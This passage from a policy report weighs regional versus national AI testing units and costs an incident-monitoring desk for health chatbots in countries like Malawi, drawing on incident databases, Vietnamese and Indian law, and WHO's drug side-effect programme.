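| | One regional institute | 40 small units | A hub and 28 small units |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Languages** | About 20 | Up to 120, with many duplicates | Up to 84 in the units, plus the hub's own |
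| **Demanding agent tests** | Yes | Few | Yes, at the hub |
| **Access to local records** | Each country must agree | Easiest, under national law | Through the units |
| **Host country's influence** | High | None over the other units | High over the hub only |
| **If two engineers leave** | Work slows | A unit may stop testing | The hub can cover for a unit |

Small units cover more languages than a regional institute, though even 120 of them would leave most languages untested. Africa alone has more than 2,000 documented languages, and the Masakhane African Language Hub works on about 50 of them, as its director, Chenai Chair, said at the New Delhi launch. A regional institute is better suited to work that needs specialists, a secure laboratory or expensive agent runs.

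National units also have a legal advantage. Malawi's parliament can let national testers inspect a hospital's chatbot records, but a regional institute in Nairobi would need Malawi's permission each time, or a treaty that grants it in advance. But a government can silence its own national unit more easily than a regional institute. Neighbouring countries can reduce that risk by holding copies of the unit's results and publishing them if the unit can't.

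The government hosting a regional institute issues visas to its staff and can complicate its taxes or lease. An office in Nairobi would be exposed to such pressure if the institute were about to publish damaging test results for a product that Kenya's government had bought. The founding agreement should therefore give the host government no veto over tests or reports, and the institute should keep working copies of its test sets in a second country.

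The hub with 28 units looks like the best use of $10 million where many countries buy the same products. If it tested six products a year, the hub would spend $1.2 million on the full evaluations and each unit would spend $120,000 on its supplements. Together, the hub and units would spend $4.56 million, compared with $33.6 million for separate full evaluations in all 28 countries. Each unit would have about half its budget left for products that only its own country uses.

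Each unit should also keep its own copies of the questions, scoring guide and software, so that it can run the tests itself if the hub loses its funding or delays an awkward report.

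## Paying for incident monitoring

Testers find the failures they think to look for. Many others turn up only when somebody is hurt using the product, and testers learn about these through incident monitoring. None of the budgets worked out earlier includes money for this monitoring.

### One report, from a clinic to a correction

Suppose a mother in Lilongwe asks the health ministry's chatbot, in Chichewa, how much malaria medicine to give her two-year-old, and it replies with an adult dose. The child falls ill and recovers, and a nurse works out what happened.

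1. **Intake.** The nurse phones or messages a reporting desk. Somebody there has to speak Chichewa and take the report without making her open an account.
2. **Checking.** A case officer asks for the record of the conversation and the version of the model that was running. The supplier may refuse, so the desk needs a law or a contract clause that makes companies keep these records and hand them over.
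3. **Classification.** The officer enters the product, the language, the type of harm and its severity, using the same definitions as other countries so that Zambia can search for the same fault.
4. **Analysis.** An engineer puts the question to the chatbot again in many wordings and looks for earlier reports like it. One bad answer in 500 needs a different response from one in three.
5. **Warning or correction.** The desk alerts the supplier, the clinics and neighbouring countries, and the ministry switches off dosing advice until the supplier fixes it. The desk also tells the nurse what happened, which gives her a reason to report the next case.

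If 1,000 reports arrive in a year and each takes 20 minutes to log, logging takes 333 hours. Checking 300 of them for four hours each adds 1,200 hours, and investigating the 30 most serious for 30 hours each adds 900. Two case officers could handle the total of about 2,400 hours and still have time to visit clinics. The budget below uses the same pay levels as the small testing unit, and the other amounts are assumptions.

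| Item | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| Two case officers at $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Half an engineer's time | $15,000 |
| A quarter of a lawyer's time | $7,500 |
| Phone line, messages and radio announcements | $12,000 |
| Secure records | $5,500 |
| Overhead: 20% | $16,000 |
| **Total** | **$96,000** |

Project grants suit incident monitoring badly because rare failures take years to show up. If a fault harms one user in 100,000 and a chatbot has 500,000 users a year, it harms five people a year. If one in five of them reports it, the monitoring desk gets one report a year, so a two-year grant would end after about two reports. The reporting line also has to stay open, since a nurse who gets no answer probably won't call again.

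### Where the global databases get their reports

The two best-known public databases start from published reports, mostly news, and rarely hear from the person harmed.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor takes its news from Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models then sort the events into incidents (actual harm), hazards (possible harm) and unrelated news. The OECD does not independently verify the articles. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supports the monitor, and in 2025 the OECD was developing a way for people to submit reports directly.

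The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteers to submit articles and on human editors to review them. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,460 incidents in the database, compared with 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD monitor. Only 123 named contributors had supplied 84% of the database's submissions.

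Funding for the AI Incident Database (AIID) is precarious. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended a $100,000 grant to maintain it, enough to run the Lilongwe desk for about a year. In January 2026, McGregor reported in *Funding the AIID* that traffic had outgrown the free capacity of the database's servers. In one month, users had transferred enough data to download the whole database nearly 80,000 times. McGregor, who works on the database, considers philanthropy a poor fit for maintenance and wants sponsorship from companies that sell risk and compliance services.

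Those companies have a commercial interest in good incident data, so they may well keep paying. But the trial offers sponsors "direct input into the development of the database". The database's operators should publish what each sponsor asks for and give sponsors no say in which incidents to accept.

### How much they miss

Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people, but *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* (Iradukunda, 2026) reports that African incidents averaged about 1.3% of the OECD monitor's total between February 2020 and July 2026, and about 4.2% of the AI Incident Database's. Most of the African records concern deepfakes, scams and fraud, which are easier to spot than a biased loan system.

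*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found a similar imbalance in AIAAIC, a third public database. In May 2024, 46.9% of its 905 incidents were from the United States and 2.3% were from India, though India has four times as many people. The paper also found that four named contributors had submitted about half the incidents in the AI Incident Database, and that its most common sources were outlets such as the *Guardian*, the *Verge* and the *New York Times*.

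Reliance on English-language news explains part of this. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes the AI Incident Database's media reports as almost exclusively English. Some contributors now use translation software, and the database scans African news and fact-checking services. These methods help only if a journalist has reported the incident, and newspapers are unlikely to cover a single wrong dose in Lilongwe.

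Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps between a harm and a database record. Somebody must detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and report it. The people who run the database must then find the report and judge that it falls within scope. If 80% of cases pass each step, 26% reach the database, but if only 50% do, fewer than 2% reach it. Fairly ordinary differences in newspapers, record-keeping and legal aid could therefore produce a seventeen-fold difference in the number of incidents recorded.

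Other errors inflate the count. The OECD monitor may treat articles published more than four days apart as separate events, so a famous American case could appear several times. But a single entry can also cover thousands of crimes. The OECD's *AI Drives 55% of Cybercrime Across Africa* (2026) is one record, based on an INTERPOL report that put losses at $484 million.

Africa's low count may also reflect lower use of AI rather than unrecorded harm. To tell which, an analyst needs to know how many people use a product as well as how many it harmed. Mengesha and colleagues tried this for American users who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. After removing duplicates and general trend stories from the OECD monitor, they found one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025. They estimated that such conversations rose from 4 million to 12 million over the same period, and that those in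 which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. By these estimates, the share of conversations with a harmful response fell from 60% to about 33%, even though the total number rose.

The estimate depends heavily on figures that OpenAI published about ChatGPT, which the researchers applied to other companies' products. Their model gave only a 59% chance that use had grown while harm per conversation fell. A ministry in Dhaka could not attempt the calculation for Bangla unless companies told it how many people there use their chatbots.

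### Reporting systems in Vietnam and India

Vietnam has gone furthest in incident monitoring among lower-income countries. The National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines a serious incident as one that causes, or is likely to cause, significant damage to things such as life, health, property or human rights. Developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. Deployers and users must record and report the incident. All reports go through one government portal, and officials can ask a company to suspend or recall its system.

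A decree in May 2026 set Vietnam's deadlines for reporting AI incidents. MLex's *Vietnam finalizes AI implementation decree, relaxes incident-reporting timelines* (2026) describes them as looser than those in earlier drafts. According to the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins, providers and deployers have 72 hours to make a first report on an urgent incident and five working days for other serious ones. They must also preserve the relevant logs and follow up within 15 days.

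Mengesha and colleagues wrote that no jurisdiction outside the EU, California and New York required AI incident reports as of May 2026, so they appear to have missed Vietnam. Its law gives officials most of the powers that the Lilongwe desk would need. The law's main weakness is that its list of what the portal will publish includes the results of safety assessments and penalties but not incident reports, so a hospital in Hanoi might not learn about a failure in Da Nang.

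India does not appear to have a working national system, but the news site New Kerala reports that the government intends to create a national AI incident database adapted to Indian conditions. Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure* describes guidelines still in development for sectors such as telecoms and power. These would not cover a chatbot's medical advice. CeRAI, the responsible-AI centre in Madras, has proposed an independent ombudsman to supervise linked databases in each sector, partly because India has no enforcement agency for AI incidents like the one it has for cybersecurity.

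### Sixty years of drug side effects

Medicine already has a shared database that poor countries can use cheaply. After thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, ten countries began pooling reports of suspected side effects through WHO in 1968. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden now runs the programme and its database, VigiBase, which held more than 40 million reports by the end of 2024. The centre has about 200 staff and supports more than 180 member countries and regions.

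The centre funds itself by selling products and services, most notably WHODrug, a coded dictionary of medicines, and its only other outside money is grants for particular projects, according to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Scientifically and financially independent*. WHO and the Swedish government each appoint three members of its board. Selling products is better than relying on sponsorship, because a drug company needs the dictionary whatever is reported about its products. An AI database could try to sell something similar, such as a coded list of models and versions, but it would first have to persuade companies and regulators to adopt the list.

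Member countries can search VigiBase and get tools for storing and analysing their own reports. In return, the centre asks them to send reports at least once a quarter. Poorer countries can license the main tool, VigiFlow, at low cost. The free version, which had fewer functions, no longer exists.

Even so, WHO's African Region, with about 15% of the world's people, had supplied only about 1% of the reports by October 2023, according to *Pharmacovigilance processes in low- and middle-income countries*. Forty-four African countries had joined, and AUDA-NEPAD, the African Union's development agency, promotes a free phone app that sends reports straight to a national centre, so the obstacle was neither membership nor the lack of a form.

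Isah and Opadeyi (2023), in *Funding and Financial Sustainability of Pharmacovigilance*, blame a shortage of money, staff and equipment in the national centres. Governments see medicines as a benefit and neglect the cost of monitoring their harms, while donor money tends to be ad hoc. This explanation fits the programme's design, in which countries share the software and database but each pays its own people to collect and check reports.

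Brazil had to adapt the shared tool for local use. Its old national system kept failing, and officials expected a replacement to cost millions of dollars and take about two years, so they chose VigiFlow instead (Vogler, Conesa and colleagues, *Electronic Reporting Systems in Pharmacovigilance*, 2020). The software was cheap, but Brazilian staff still had to translate 395 terms and 116 help texts. Almost 30% of the 2,700 medical terms they checked in the official Portuguese version differed from Brazilian usage. They also renamed the system VigiMed because they thought the English name might put people off.

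Patients no longer had to register before reporting, and the public form supplied more than half of the new system's reports in its first year. Total reports rose by 62.6%, though part of that increase was probably a recovery, because the old system had been partly out of action in early 2018. The researchers were also not independent, since they worked for the Brazilian regulator and the Uppsala centre. The improvement in sharing reports was clearer. Staff had previously retyped reports to share them, and only 10% of those in the old system reached VigiBase with an assessment of whether the drug was to blame, compared with all the reports in VigiFlow in 2019.

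Steady attention can improve reporting in poor countries too. *Progress in Immunization Safety Monitoring* counted seven African countries reporting vaccine side effects in 2010 and 27 out of 47 in 2019. However, richer countries passed their reports on to VigiBase more often, so some of the reports that seem to be missing from poorer countries may exist in national files.

### Four ways to pay

| Source | What it supplies | How long it lasts | Main threat to independence |
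|---|---|---|---|
| Company reporting duties | Reports and records, but no money | As long as the law | Companies judge what is serious |
| A share of a levy | Salaries, where AI sales are large | As long as the levy | The finance ministry diverts the money |
| A grant to a shared database | Software, hosting and common definitions | Until the grant ends | Funders or sponsors steer the database |
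| A unit in an existing agency | Offices, lawyers and perhaps legal powers | As long as the agency's budget | The government hides its own failures |

**Reporting duties** are useful because only the company may know how many people received the same bad answer. But a company can't report harm it never hears about, and it has reason to call a serious incident minor, so the state still has to pay someone to check. Poorer countries also can't count on learning much from reports filed elsewhere. EU authorities have no mandate to combine or publish the reports they receive, and the California and New York laws cover only the most serious incidents at a few frontier developers.

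**Funding the desk from a levy** has a precedent in the EU, where drug companies pay fees, some of them annual, for side-effect monitoring (European Medicines Agency, 2023). Isah and Opadeyi suggest a tax on drug sales to fund African monitoring centres. The desk would cost $96,000, or 3.2% of the $3 million levy described earlier, a share that is easy to justify. In Malawi, a 1% levy would cover only an eighth of that cost.

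A grant to a shared database would benefit many countries at once. Rich funders have a selfish reason to give one, because a model that fails in Africa may fail the same way elsewhere. Iradukunda cites a July 2026 report that Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, had got past the safeguards of several leading chatbots and used them to plan attacks. Those chatbots are available almost everywhere. But VigiBase's experience suggests that if a grant paid only for software, the number of reports from Africa would stay low. A funder could require that, say, half the money go to people who collect and check reports in countries the database barely covers.

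**A unit inside an existing agency** is the most practical start for a small country. If the host supplied the lawyer and covered the overhead, the desk would cost $72,500. A consumer agency is used to handling complaints from the public. A data-protection authority can often demand personal records, and in many countries it supervises ministries as well as companies. A cybersecurity agency is good at handling urgent reports from organisations. IANS's *SEBI launches two portals to bolster cybersecurity, incident reporting across securities market* (2026) reports that India's securities regulator launched a revamped portal for such reports in August 2026. But a nurse is unlikely to think of calling a cybersecurity agency, and these agencies usually keep reports confidential.

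For health chatbots, the best host may be the national side-effect centre, because nurses already report to it. The centre would need a separate form, since VigiFlow handles only medicines and vaccines, and new money, since these centres are already short-staffed. In most African countries the centre is part of the medicines regulator, under the same government that buys the chatbots. The desk's rules should therefore require it to publish anonymised reports every month, including those about the ministry's own products, and send copies to an outside database.
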